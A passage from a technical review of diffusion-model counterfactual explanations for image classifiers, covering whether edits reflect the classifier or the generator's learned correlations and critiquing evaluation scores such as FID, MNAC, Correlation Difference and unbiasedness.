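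The classifier thus affects the embeddings only through how it sorts the images. Two classifiers that sort them identically produce the same embeddings, apart from randomness in training, even if one relies on skin and the other on hair. In the two-attribute model, the average face predicted "old" differs from the average face predicted "young" by a multiple of $Sw$. With $r=0.6$, the groups formed by the age-only classifier differ in both age and hair colour, in the proportions $(1,0.6)$. Hair colour therefore gets into the embedding before editing starts. Using less noise in the edit may make the hair change smaller, but the embedding still encodes greyer hair.

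One remedy would be to learn the embeddings from photographs in which age and hair colour are uncorrelated. The predicted groups would then differ in hair colour only if the classifier used hair colour or something correlated with it.

Avoiding gradients also makes it harder to limit the edit. In a test on 1,000 faces, Jeanneret and colleagues raised the flip rate for smiling from 30.1% to 95.0% by using more noise and stronger guidance. But the similarity between the original and edited faces fell from 0.90 to 0.63, where 1 means identical.

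On street scenes, where a classifier decided whether a car should stop or drive on, TIME changed most of the picture. One edit from "stop" to "drive on" removed red lights and added motion blur. A classifier could use either, but photographs taken from moving cars are presumably blurrier, so the embedding could have captured the blur even if it didn't affect the classifier's decision.

### ACE: an attack through the denoiser

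ACE, from the same group as DiME, uses adversarial attacks. It searches for a small change to the photograph that flips the label, but it runs the classifier on the changed photograph after the generator has noised and denoised it. This process is likely to remove faint noise, so the attack has to find a change that remains. Farid and colleagues point out that the gradient must pass back through the denoising steps at every update.

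The classifier's signal is therefore direct, but the generator filters it, as in the earlier calculation with $J^\top\nabla f$. The edit can still include accompanying changes and miss patterns that the denoiser erases.

ACE then uses the generator again in an inpainting step, which keeps most of the original pixels and redraws only the regions that changed. Jeanneret and colleagues report that for smiling, in the version of ACE that favours changes to few pixels, inpainting reduced the average number of attributes that an oracle counted as changed from 2.33 to 1.56, while the flip rate fell only from 95.7% to 95.0%. About a third of the attribute changes were therefore unnecessary for the flip, although the oracle may have misread some of the blurrier images made without inpainting. Inpainting cannot separate attributes in the same place, such as wrinkles around the mouth and a moustache.

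Restricting edits to small changes can also hide features that a classifier uses. In the street scenes, ACE mostly made small edits such as changing red traffic lights. Jeanneret and colleagues consider these edits accurate but too constrained to reveal other learned features. Schrodi and colleagues found that the same version of ACE flipped only 47% of images between zebra and sorrel, a reddish-brown horse, where the edit has to change the animal's whole coat.

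### Edits in the generator's code

A diffusion autoencoder is a diffusion model with an added encoder that summarises each image in a short code, typically 512 numbers. A second, much larger code stores fine details such as the arrangement of individual hairs. Moving the short code in a suitable direction changes a recognisable attribute, so a method can edit every image using the same direction.

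Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, train a linear classifier directly on these codes. Its weights $n$ and offset $b$ define a flat boundary, and the edit reflects the code $z$ to the other side:

$$z'=z-2\,\frac{n\cdot z+b}{\|n\|^2}\,n$$

Building the classifier on the generator's codes is meant to avoid the gap between a classifier and a separate generator. It does so in the space of codes, because the edit there follows the classifier's weights exactly. But the method can explain only a classifier built this way, not a network that a hospital already uses.

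The decoder also determines what the change in the code looks like. Many of the study's images were scans centred on one vertebra and labelled by whether it was fractured, but the neighbouring vertebrae were also visible. If the code represents the shapes of all these vertebrae together, an edit that fractures the central one may also deform its neighbours. The edited image alone would not show whether the neighbours' shape affects the score.

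In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) look for a direction in the image's code that flips an existing classifier's label, using only the classifier's outputs. They take a single source image, make many small random changes to its code, decode the results and run the classifier on them. A small proxy network learns to predict the classifier's output from the code, and its gradient gives the direction. On high-resolution celebrity faces, one such direction flipped 97.5% of the labels for smiling and 96.0% for age.

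These flip rates do not mean that the direction describes how the classifier judges each face. Let $G_0$ be the derivative of the decoded image with respect to the code at the source image, and $G_1$ the same derivative at the face being edited. If the proxy is accurate and the term for perceptual distance is left out, a small step of size $\lambda$ changes the new face by

$$\Delta x\approx\lambda\,G_1G_0^\top\nabla f(x_0)$$

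The gradient $\nabla f(x_0)$ is computed at the source image $x_0$. When the edit is applied to a new face, the classifier only helps to set the size of the step, while the decoder determines what the step changes. In the examples, one age direction changed a woman's skin and mouth, but in two men it changed mainly the upper lip. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that this may be because older men often have moustaches. The correlation between age and moustaches could be in the classifier, the generator or both.

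They also computed age directions from five source images. The directions flipped the label at almost the same rate, averaging 96.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but they changed faces in noticeably different ways. Any single direction is therefore one of several ways to flip the label.

Sobieski and Biecek warn that methods without access to gradients tend to introduce irrelevant changes, because they get less information from the classifier. According to the oracle, age edits of the high-resolution faces changed an average of 4.51 attributes with their method and 4.19 with TIME, but only 2.10 with DiME. On the smaller CelebA images, the averages were much closer, at 3.31 for their method and 3.13 for DiME, so access to gradients is not the only factor.

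To identify the relevant changes, they divide the change in the classifier's output at each step of the edit by the change in each pixel, and combine the results into a heat map. In one smile edit, the map highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose and gave almost no weight to changes in a hair clip. But all the pixels change together, so if two pixels each change at a constant rate throughout the edit, the formula gives them equal weight even if the classifier uses only one.

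*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed direction with a learned flow, which moves different codes in different directions. Its experiments use image generators other than diffusion models, although the flow is trained much like one. The flow learns from codes paired with the classifier's predicted labels. To edit an image, it partly removes the information associated with the current label and adds information associated with the target label. As with TIME, this information includes anything that differs between the predicted groups, whether or not the classifier uses it.

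LeapFactual was designed to address two problems: gradients can fade before the edit reaches the target class, and edits can stop just past the classifier's boundary without looking like the new class. To address the second problem, an optional injection step continues the edit after the label has flipped. Cao and colleagues tested the counterfactuals as extra training data for a galaxy classifier with 81.1% accuracy. Adding counterfactuals made without injection lowered the accuracy to 79.7%, while adding those made with injection raised it to 82.4%. The injected changes make the counterfactuals better examples of the class, but the label had already flipped without them.

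### Signals and checks for each method

The checks in the last column vary or remove one source while keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

| Method | Classifier signal | Other signals | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | Gradient at every step | Robust helper's gradient | Run the helper alone |
| LDCE | Gradient where it passes the filter | Generator's response to the label or prompt | Replace the gradient with random directions |
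| TIME | Predicted labels, test for a flip | Everything else that differs between the groups | Learn embeddings from photographs with uncorrelated attributes |
| ACE | Gradient through the denoiser | Generator's denoising and inpainting | Denoise and inpaint the same regions without the attack |
| Linear classifier on codes | Weights of that classifier | Attributes that the code and decoder combine | Change one attribute in the image and encode it again |
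| Global Counterfactual Directions | Outputs near one source image, step size | Decoder's response for each new face | Compare directions from several source images |
| LeapFactual | Predicted labels, test for a flip | Group differences, injection after the flip | Compare edits with and without injection, and retrain the flow on uncorrelated attributes |

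## What evidence is there that edits carry the generator's correlations?

The two-attribute model predicts that a generator will add correlated attributes to an edit, but only experiments can show whether real generators do so. The most informative experiments leave the classifier under study out of the edit, so it cannot cause the added changes. An ordinary counterfactual is weaker evidence because its classifier and generator usually learned from similar photographs and may both link the same attributes.

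### Adding beards to women

Very few women in CelebA have beards, so adding a beard to a woman's face conflicts with the generator's prior. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, by Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, tested whether two methods could make this edit to photographs while keeping the faces female, and used a separate classifier to check the results. The paper's own method, C-VCE, succeeded in 1.3% of cases. L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed images, succeeded in 74.8%.

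C-VCE edits images through a concept layer in the middle of its generator and does not explain an external classifier. The layer is a set of numbers that stand for attributes such as "smiling" or "female". The network estimates these numbers from the noisy image and uses them to predict the noise. It learned to do both from CelebA's photographs and attribute labels. To request a beard on a woman, the user changes the value for "beard" to 1 and keeps "female" at 1. The concept layer then determines how the picture changes, within regions selected by a classifier's gradient.

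The method works well when the request fits the prior, with a flip rate of 97.9% for smiling. The drop to 1.3% therefore probably reflects the rarity of bearded women in CelebA. A test on clean-shaven men would have made this more certain, since beards may be harder to add than smiles.

A short calculation shows how both results can arise. Suppose that a beard has probability $p$ given the noised photograph, and that guidance of strength $s$ multiplies the odds of a beard by $e^s$. The probability $q$ of a beard in the edit then satisfies

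$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{s}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guidance strength of $s=3$ raises the probability of a smile from 0.5 to 0.95, but raises that of a beard only from 0.001 to 0.02. Increasing $s$ to 8 brings the beard to 0.75. A prior can therefore suppress an edit under moderate guidance, and strong guidance can override it.

Overriding the prior made the images worse. The beards L-DVCE added looked pasted on, and in the smile test its strongest settings produced white patches and glowing teeth. The two methods differ in other ways besides guidance strength, so the gap between their success rates does not isolate its effect.

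Oueslati and colleagues write that C-VCE suppressed the edit and preserved the original features. In their example images, however, the C-VCE result is labeled "Female = 0" and "Beard = 1", which would mean that the face became male as well as bearded. Either outcome follows the correlation between beards and male faces in CelebA, since the edit either adds no beard or also makes the face male.

This is good evidence that a generator's correlations can control an edit, because the request went to the generator's own concept layer. It does not show how often the same thing happens in counterfactuals for an external classifier. L-DVCE is closer to that case, and its guidance usually overcame the prior.

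### Makeup, hair and glasses

When Oueslati and colleagues used C-VCE to make female faces male, the edits removed makeup but kept long hair. They explain that CelebA contains men with long hair, whereas makeup correlates more strongly with sex. They don't report how often this happened, but the edits involved no classifier under study, so one could not have caused the makeup's removal.

DiME added makeup when it turned men into women. C-VCE's edits show that a generator trained on CelebA can change makeup along with sex by itself. But DiME's classifier was also trained on CelebA and could have learned the same correlation, so the makeup could have come from either network.

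Jeanneret and colleagues also made gender edits with DiVE, an older method that uses a different kind of generator. They describe DiVE as adding "women-like" features, in contrast to the clear makeup in DiME's edits. The makeup might therefore come from DiME's generator, but DiVE's images are also blurrier and might not show lipstick clearly even if the classifier pushed the edit toward it.

Age edits raise the same problem with more attributes. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) explained a regressor, a network that outputs a number instead of a class, by editing photographs until the predicted age reached a chosen value. One of their methods adapts ACE and changes pixels, and the other changes the short code of a diffusion autoencoder.

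In a photograph of a person whose predicted age was 20, the ACE-based edits towards older ages mostly darkened the skin and deepened the lines around the eyes and mouth. The code-based edits also changed the jaw, neck, lips, teeth and hair volume, and the edit to age 40 added an earring. Across the test photographs, an oracle counted an average of 2.68 changed attributes for the ACE-based method and 3.61 for the code-based method.

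Both methods explained the same regressor, so the regressor alone cannot account for the difference. But the methods use different generators and search for edits in different ways. The comparison therefore shows that the editing method affects which changes a viewer sees, but not how much of that effect comes from the generator's learned correlations.

The training data also do not establish whether the correlations in the edits come from the regressor or the generator. The regressor reused the features of a CelebA-HQ classifier and learned ages from more than 500,000 other photographs. The diffusion autoencoder learned from FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr. Hair thins and jaws change with age in all of these collections, so a classifier and a generator can learn the same correlation even if they have no training photographs in common.

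Some accompanying changes can occur without a correlation. Ha and Bender also tested their methods on simple images of a red square on a plain background, where the regressor predicted how red the square was. The background's brightness was irrelevant, but the code-based method changed it by 0.032 on average, compared with 0.012 for the ACE-based method. The code-based method also lost the images' fine noise pattern and, in one example, moved the square slightly. The likely cause is imperfect reconstruction, because the decoder has to rebuild the entire image from its codes.

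Ha and Bender tested the regressor more directly for one attribute, glasses. The code-based edits often added glasses to make young people look older, so they took original photographs, masked the area around the eyes and used a separate image editor to add glasses there. The predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. This is good evidence that the regressor relies on glasses, and it agrees with the glasses test by Schrodi and colleagues. Having the editor redraw the same area without glasses would have controlled for any effect of the redrawing itself. They did not test the earring, hair or jaw in this way, so those changes could still come from either network.

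In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that ACE's edits from young to old gave some women dark patches on the chin, which they attribute to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. A generator that had learned this correlation would probably also have learned that women rarely have beards, so its prior should work against the patches. A classifier that associates dark chins with age could push the edit to add one to any face. The patches therefore seem more likely to come from the classifier, although the researchers did not test this.

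### Earrings and beards in generated faces

Researchers met the same problem before diffusion models became common. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out which attributes cause errors in gender classifiers. They planned to compare the classifiers' errors on generated faces that differed in a single attribute. They used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, in which an image generator is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

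The researchers generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate attributes such as hair length, skin colour and perceived gender. For each attribute $j$ they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the generator's code. The model's weights $n_j$ give a direction in the space of codes along which the attribute changes. But a step of size $\lambda$ along $n_j$ also changes the predicted score for another attribute $k$ by

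$$\lambda\,n_k\cdot n_j$$

This is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. In the researchers' examples, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They used no gender classifier to choose the direction or make the edit, so the change must have come from the generator and the linear models they had fitted to its generated faces.

To correct this, they replaced each $n_j$ with a direction perpendicular to all the other attributes' weights. In their examples, changing hair length no longer changed perceived gender. But lengthening the hair still sometimes added a beard to a male face, even though facial hair was one of the rated attributes. Edits that turned dark-skinned men into women also tended to add earrings, which the method could not correct for because nobody had rated them.

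The earrings in Ha and Bender's edit to age 40 may not mean that their regressor relies on earrings. Their diffusion autoencoder was trained on FFHQ, the same dataset as StyleGAN2, which added earrings without any classifier when it changed gender. The diffusion autoencoder may have added them without the regressor relying on them, but this is only a possibility because Ha and Bender's edit changed age, not gender.

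Because their edits might not have worked as intended, Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate every edited face again, and used these ratings to estimate each attribute's separate effect on the classifiers' errors. They removed unclear or unrealistic images and children's faces, which left 5,335 faces. Hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender all affected the errors, while skin colour had a negligible effect. On real photographs of members of parliament, the same classifiers had made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Skin colour correlates with hair length in those photographs, which probably explains the different result.

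Even so, the beards added along with longer hair may have hidden the hair's effect. Longer hair hardly increased the classifiers' errors on men, and the researchers suspect this is because a beard makes a face easier to classify as male.

### Removing disease from chest X-rays

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence from diffusion models outside face photographs. They trained a text-to-image generator on 487,680 chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's summary or a list of findings. They edited scans by changing the text prompt, without guidance from a classifier.

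One scan showed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse) and a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The researchers prompted the generator with "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal X-ray, and it removed both the pneumothorax and the drain. They conclude that the generator had learned that the two occur together.

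However, the drain may have disappeared because the prompt describes the whole scan as normal, which could mean a scan without a drain. With the narrower prompt "No pneumothorax", an edit of another scan kept most of the drain but failed to remove the pneumothorax properly and distorted other parts of the body. These are single examples, and the researchers do not report how often drains disappeared.

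Another test avoids the vague prompt. DiffEdit, an existing editing method, finds the region to edit by comparing the generator's responses to two prompts. Pérez-García and colleagues gave it prompts that described the drain in the same way and differed only in whether there was a pneumothorax, yet the region it selected often included the drain. The word "pneumothorax" therefore affected the generator's response at the drain, even though both prompts included the drain. LDCE's filter also relies on the generator's response to a prompt, so a similar correlation could influence which parts of a classifier's gradient the filter keeps.

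Their COVID-19 edits are weaker evidence of a learned correlation. Removing signs of the disease also removed the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. All the scans with COVID-19 came from one Spanish collection, and a classifier could recognise them by these letters. But the generator was not trained on that collection, so it could not have learned the link from it. The researchers suggest, more plausibly, that editing unfamiliar scans makes them look more like the generator's training images in general.

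To keep the drain in place, they developed RadEdit, which applies the prompt only inside a mask around the pneumothorax. After every denoising step, it restores the original image inside a second mask around the drain. The generator may adjust the rest of the scan, but without guidance from the prompt. This produced 628 scans with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with only 16 in the real test set.

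A classifier trained on scans in which drains and pneumothoraces usually occurred together correctly classified 93.3% of the real test scans but 17.9% of the edited ones. A second classifier, trained on other scans and also taught to outline drains, correctly classified 93.7% of the real scans and 81.7% of the edited ones. The first classifier therefore relied heavily on drains, and the edits were not generally misleading.

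In this case, the generator and the classifier had learned the same correlation. An edit that removed the drain along with the pneumothorax would have flipped the first classifier's label, but a viewer might well have attributed the flip to the missing pneumothorax. So finding a correlation in the generator is not evidence that the classifier ignores the correlated attribute.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives a general reason to expect that even minor text-guided edits can introduce spurious changes. A prompt does not specify which attributes cause which others, so the generator relies on correlations in its training data.

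### When guidance amplifies other attributes

Attributes can also change because the editing procedure exaggerates what is already in the image. *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a model that edits chest X-rays according to an assumed causal graph. The graph treats a patient's sex, for example, as independent of whether there is fluid around the lungs, so changing one should not affect the other. But the edits also affected attributes they were not meant to change.

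"Mitigating Attribute Amplification in Counterfactual Image Generation" found that editing one attribute of a chest X-ray can exaggerate others. It traced the problem to the auxiliary classifiers used to train the generator, which push each edited image towards hard labels that treat every attribute as fully present or fully absent. Editing the patient's sex may therefore make a small amount of fluid look more obvious. Soft labels, which allow intermediate values, substantially reduced the effect. This amplification comes from the training procedure and can occur even when the two attributes are uncorrelated in the data. The generator was not a diffusion model, so the result does not carry over directly to methods such as DiME.

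Xia, Sinclair and colleagues report a related problem in *Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning* (2025). When a classifier or regressor guides an edit to a single structure, such as a change in the area of the left lung, unwanted changes can appear across the whole image.

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) identifies a form of amplification specific to diffusion models. The generator here receives a list of attributes as its condition, and guidance strengthens its response to that list. Suppose that $a$ is the attribute to be changed, $b$ stands for the attributes that should stay the same, and the two groups are independent given the image. Guidance with weight $w$ then aims for the distribution

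$$p_w(x)\propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)^w\,p(b\mid x)^w$$

The same weight $w$ applies to both groups, so raising it to make a face look older may also broaden a slight smile if $b$ includes "smiling".

The proposed remedy gives each group its own weight, so that $w_a$ can be large while $w_b$ stays small. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* reports that this significantly reduced spurious changes in natural and medical images and made edits easier to reverse. The generator stayed the same and there was no external classifier, so the improvement must have come from the weights.

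This form of amplification could occur in TIME, whose embeddings describe everything the images in a predicted class have in common. When a label is hard to flip, strengthening the guidance may exaggerate all of these attributes together. This cannot happen in DiME or DVCE, because they do not give their generators a list of attributes.

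## Can the usual scores tell the two sources apart?

Papers on diffusion counterfactuals usually report a set of scores averaged over many edits. To separate the classifier's influence from the generator's, a score would have to get worse when an edit changes something the classifier does not use. For example, a classifier might judge age only by wrinkles. If two edits add the same wrinkles to a young face but one also turns the hair grey, the other should score better because it shows more accurately what the classifier uses.

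### Flip rate, image quality and closeness

The flip rate is the same for both edits because the classifier doesn't use hair, so turning the hair grey doesn't change its output. The same is true of any score that uses only the classifier's output on the finished image, such as the average change in the classifier's confidence, which *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) reports for FastDiME, a faster version of DiME.

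The usual score for image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features in the edited and the real images:

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower values are better. Applying the formula directly to the earlier model's two attributes gives the wrong edit the better score. Suppose that the correlation between age and grey hair is 0.6 and that every edit reverses a face's age from $x_1$ to $-x_1$. If the hair stays the same, the edited faces have a correlation of −0.6, and the distance is 0.8. If the hair also changes by 0.6 units per unit of age, the edited faces have exactly the original distribution, and the distance is 0. Real FID uses many more features, but it also gives better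 scores to edits that look like typical photographs.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduced ACE, corrects a different problem with FID. Editing leaves most pixels unchanged, so FID is too favourable when it compares the edits with the photographs they were made from. The corrected version, sFID, compares the edits with other photographs, but it still gives better scores to typical images.

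Closeness scores measure how far the edit is from the original. For faces, a common one is the share of edits that a face-recognition network accepts as the same person as in the original. The edit with unchanged hair would probably score better, but it would do so even if the classifier relied on hair. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, leave out both FID and closeness scores. They argue that an edit can score well on closeness by spreading many small changes over the image, from which the user learns nothing.

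Leaving out failed edits can also distort these comparisons, because a method can look better simply by failing on the difficult photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues computed FID and closeness only on edits that flipped the label, and found that the older method DiVE flipped only 44.6% of labels for smiling. When they ran it for longer, its flip rate rose to 92.0%, but the share of faces recognised as the same person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%.

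### Counting the attributes that changed

The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) at least looks at hair. It relies on an oracle, usually a face-recognition network retrained to predict CelebA's 40 attributes. If $O_a(x)$ is the oracle's probability that image $x$ has attribute $a$, then for $N$ edits

$$\text{MNAC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a \mathbb 1\Big[\mathbb 1\big(O_a(\tilde x_i)>\beta\big)\neq \mathbb 1\big(O_a(x_i)>\beta\big)\Big]$$

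Here $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the statement after it is true and 0 otherwise, and the threshold $\beta$ is usually 0.5. The sum counts the attributes that the oracle finds in one image but not in the other. With a threshold of 0.5, a shift in probability from 0.45 to 0.55 counts as a change, but a shift from 0.55 to 0.99 does not.

Researchers usually treat a low MNAC as good. By this standard, DiME did better than DiVE at a similar flip rate. It changed 3.72 attributes on average for smiling, compared with 4.63 for DiVE, and 3.13 for age, compared with 4.27.

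MNAC correctly gives a lower, and therefore better, score to the age edit that leaves the hair alone, provided the oracle detects the grey hair. But it would rank the edits the same way for a classifier that relies heavily on grey hair, and that ranking would be wrong. Jeanneret and colleagues make this objection with two imaginary methods: one that reveals every spurious correlation the classifier has learned gets a high MNAC, while one that can edit only the main attribute gets a low MNAC, although it reveals less. Farid and colleagues likewise warn that a high MNAC can result from correlations in the classifier rather than a flaw in the editing method.

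Scores for a single suspected attribute can lead to the opposite mistake, attributing a change to the classifier when it came from the generator. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) trains a separate classifier to detect a spurious feature in medical images and measures how much its prediction changes between the original and the edit. The paper treats a large change as evidence that the disease classifier has "latched onto" the feature, but a generator that had learned to associate the feature with the disease could produce the same change.

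*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) runs other classifiers on each edit and compares their changes in output with that of the classifier being explained. Correlation alone sometimes gave false positives, because another classifier's output can rise and fall with the first while hardly changing. The paper therefore uses a measure that includes the size of the change. This removes trivial changes, but a large change can still come from either the classifier being explained or the image generator. The paper also finds that many relationships in the edits match correlations in the training data, which both networks could have learned.

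### Correlation Difference

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed Correlation Difference (CD) to replace the assumption that fewer changes are better. For an edit that targets attribute $q$, they record how the oracle's yes-or-no prediction for every attribute $a$ changes:

$$\delta_a(x)=O_a(\tilde x)-O_a(x)$$

Here $O_a$ is 0 or 1, so $\delta_a$ is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if it stays the same. Across all successful edits they compute the correlation $c^M_{qa}$ between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$. They compare it with $c_{qa}$, the correlation between the two attributes in the data set's labels:

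$$\text{CD}=\sum_a\big|c_{qa}-c^M_{qa}\big|$$

A low score means that attributes change together in the edits about as strongly as they occur together in the data. On CelebA's validation images, DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36. Jeanneret and colleagues concluded from the small gap that MNAC had exaggerated DiME's advantage. The scores themselves are hard to interpret without knowing what a method that changed only the target would score, which is roughly the sum of all the other attributes' absolute correlations with the target.

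CD gives the better score to the wrong one of the two age edits. Suppose that half the faces in a data set are old, half have grey hair, and the two labels have a correlation of 0.4. The classifier still uses only wrinkles. If the changes in hair also have a correlation of 0.4 with the changes in age, hair adds $|0.4-0.4|=0$ to the score, the best possible result. If the edits never change the hair, the changes have no correlation, and hair adds 0.4. The method that described the classifier correctly therefore gets the worse score.

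Only a few edits need to change the hair to get a perfect score. Suppose that there are equally many edits in each direction, and that a share $p$ of them change the hair in the matching direction while the rest leave it alone. The correlation between the changes is then $\sqrt p$, so changing the hair in 16% of edits is enough to reach the 0.4 needed for a perfect score. A generator that reproduced the data would have to change the hair in at least 40% of edits, because in this example 70% of old faces have grey hair and only 30% of young ones do. If it changed exactly 40%, always in the matching direction, the correlation would be 0.63 and hair would add 0.23 to the score, which is still better than leaving the hair alone.

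$c_{qa}$ is computed without the classifier under study, so the ideal edit according to CD is the same for a classifier that ignores hair as for one that relies almost entirely on it. The score would make sense if every classifier relied on attributes exactly as strongly as they correlate in its training data, but the edit is supposed to reveal whether a given classifier does.

The ACE and FastDiME papers both adopted CD to make up for MNAC's limitations, and *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), which extends DiME, still reports both scores. It describes CD as a check that changes stay consistent with correlations in the training data, "ensuring semantic plausibility". That description is fair, but a generator can achieve such consistency by following its prior.

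### Oracles trained on correlated data

MNAC and CD also depend on the oracle labeling attributes correctly. The usual oracle was trained on CelebA, where many attributes occur together, so it may predict one attribute from another.

The two-attribute model shows how this produces false reports. Suppose that the oracle sees exactly how old a face looks, $x_1$, but sees the hair only as $h=x_2+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ varies as much as hair colour itself. With a correlation of 0.6, its best estimate of grey hair is

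$$\hat x_2=0.39\,h+0.37\,x_1$$

If an edit makes the face one unit older and leaves the hair alone, the oracle measures 0.37 units of grey that are not there. This matches the value in the generator's table at $k=1$, because the oracle fills in unclear hair the same way the generator does. If the hair turns grey by one unit and the age stays the same, the oracle measures only 0.39 units. These errors make any method's edits appear to follow the data's correlations, which can improve that method's CD.

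The chest X-rays edited by Pérez-García and colleagues suggest how large such errors can be. If the classifier that relied heavily on chest drains had been used as an oracle, it would have classified most of the edited X-rays as still showing a collapsed lung.

Jeanneret and colleagues criticised earlier work for assuming that CelebA's attributes are uncorrelated and that a classifier trained on them can therefore safely serve as an oracle. CD nevertheless relies on such an oracle.

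Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, also warn that oracles can exploit shortcuts. Their remedy is to resample the training images so that the attributes become independent. An oracle trained on equal numbers of old and young faces for each hair colour could not use age to guess hair colour. But this works only if every combination occurs in the data, and CelebA, for example, contains very few bearded women.

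Scoring the same edits with several oracles shows how much the result depends on the oracle. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) rescored every edited scan with six independently trained models that detect fluid around the lungs. The share of edits counted as successful differed by up to 0.177 on identical images, but the rankings of the editing methods hardly changed (the average rank correlation was 0.949, where 1 means identical rankings). Comparisons between methods may therefore be more reliable than the scores, though six models can agree because they all learned the same correlation.

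### The non-adversarial rate

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that evaluation should start from what an explanation is for. In their view, an explanation should describe the model faithfully, be easy to understand and give enough information to act on. They measure ease of understanding by sparsity, which is high when an edit changes only a few attributes, and sufficient information by diversity, which is high when two edits of the same photograph change different attributes. Both scores depend on a model that extracts attributes from images. As with MNAC, changing an attribute affects the sparsity score, lowering it whether or not the classifier uses that attribute.

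The non-adversarial rate (NA) is a measure of faithfulness. It uses a second network, trained from different random starting weights to imitate the classifier under study. NA is the share of label-flipping edits that also flip this copy's label. An adversarial pattern that exploits the original's particular weights will often fail on the copy.

The rate shows failures that the flip rate misses. In one test, the researchers added a copyright tag to CelebA photographs so that the tag correlated with smiling. DiME flipped 88.5% of the labels, but only 12.4% of those edits also flipped the copy. The researchers' own method, SCE, guides its edits with a smoothed copy of the classifier. It flipped 94.0% of the labels, and all of those edits also flipped the copy.

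NA does not help tell the two age edits apart. The copy imitates a classifier that ignores hair, so it should label both edits "old". If the copy learned from photographs in which wrinkles and grey hair go together, it may even use hair itself. Grey hair would then make the copy easier to flip and raise the score of the edit that includes it.

The result also depends on how researchers train the copy. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) measures NA with a smoothed copy trained much like the one that guides its own edits. This similarity probably gives its method an advantage over methods guided by the original classifier. The method scored 100% on a version of CelebA in which blond hair strongly correlated with being female.

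### Unbiasedness

None of the scores discussed so far compares the edit with an independent measurement of what the classifier uses. Bender, Kunz and colleagues make this comparison with a score they call unbiasedness. It applies to data with two known features, such as the true feature for a task and a planted shortcut.

They first run the classifier on images in which the two features point to different classes. The feature that the predictions follow more often is the dominant one, and $\nu$ is the share of these images in which they follow it. An oracle then measures how much each feature changed in every edit. If $q$ is the share of edits in which the dominant feature changed at least as much as the other, the score is

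$$\text{unbiasedness}=\exp\!\big(-|\ln r|\big),\qquad r=\frac{q}{\nu}$$

The score equals $r$ or $1/r$, whichever is smaller, where $r$ is the share of edits in which the dominant feature changes most, divided by the share of conflicting images in which the classifier follows that feature. Suppose the classifier follows the dominant feature in 90% of the conflicting images. The score is then 100% if that feature changes most in 90% of edits, 50% if it does so in 45%, and 90% if it does so in all of them. An earlier version, called the dominant rate, was a plain ratio of this kind and could exceed 100%. SCE reached 103.9% in one test.

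The researchers tested several methods on three data sets, and the table below covers two of them. In Square, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the background's brightness. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex. In both, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the training images. DAE moves a diffusion autoencoder's code in one direction for each classifier. DiDAE, the researchers' new method, changes one component of an image's representation at a time. The values are percentages, with the standard deviation over four runs unless the table gives a single run.

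| Method | Square | CelebA-Blond |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 24.0 ± 10.3 |
| DiME | 31.6 ± 31.7 | 48.6 (one run) |
| FastDiME | 55.3 ± 43.6 | 33.5 ± 33.5 |
| SCE | 81.5 ± 6.2 | 77.9 (one run) |
| DiDAE | 96.5 ± 2.8 | 72.3 ± 9.3 |

On Square, the high scores of DiDAE and SCE were fairly stable. FastDiME's standard deviation of 43.6 means that its best and worst runs were at least 87 points apart, so its average is a poor guide to any single run. DAE scored zero because it never flipped a label. ACE also scored zero in all four runs, but it flipped few labels, so that result rests on few edits. On CelebA-Blond, SCE's lead over DiDAE is smaller than DiDAE's standard deviation and comes from a single run.

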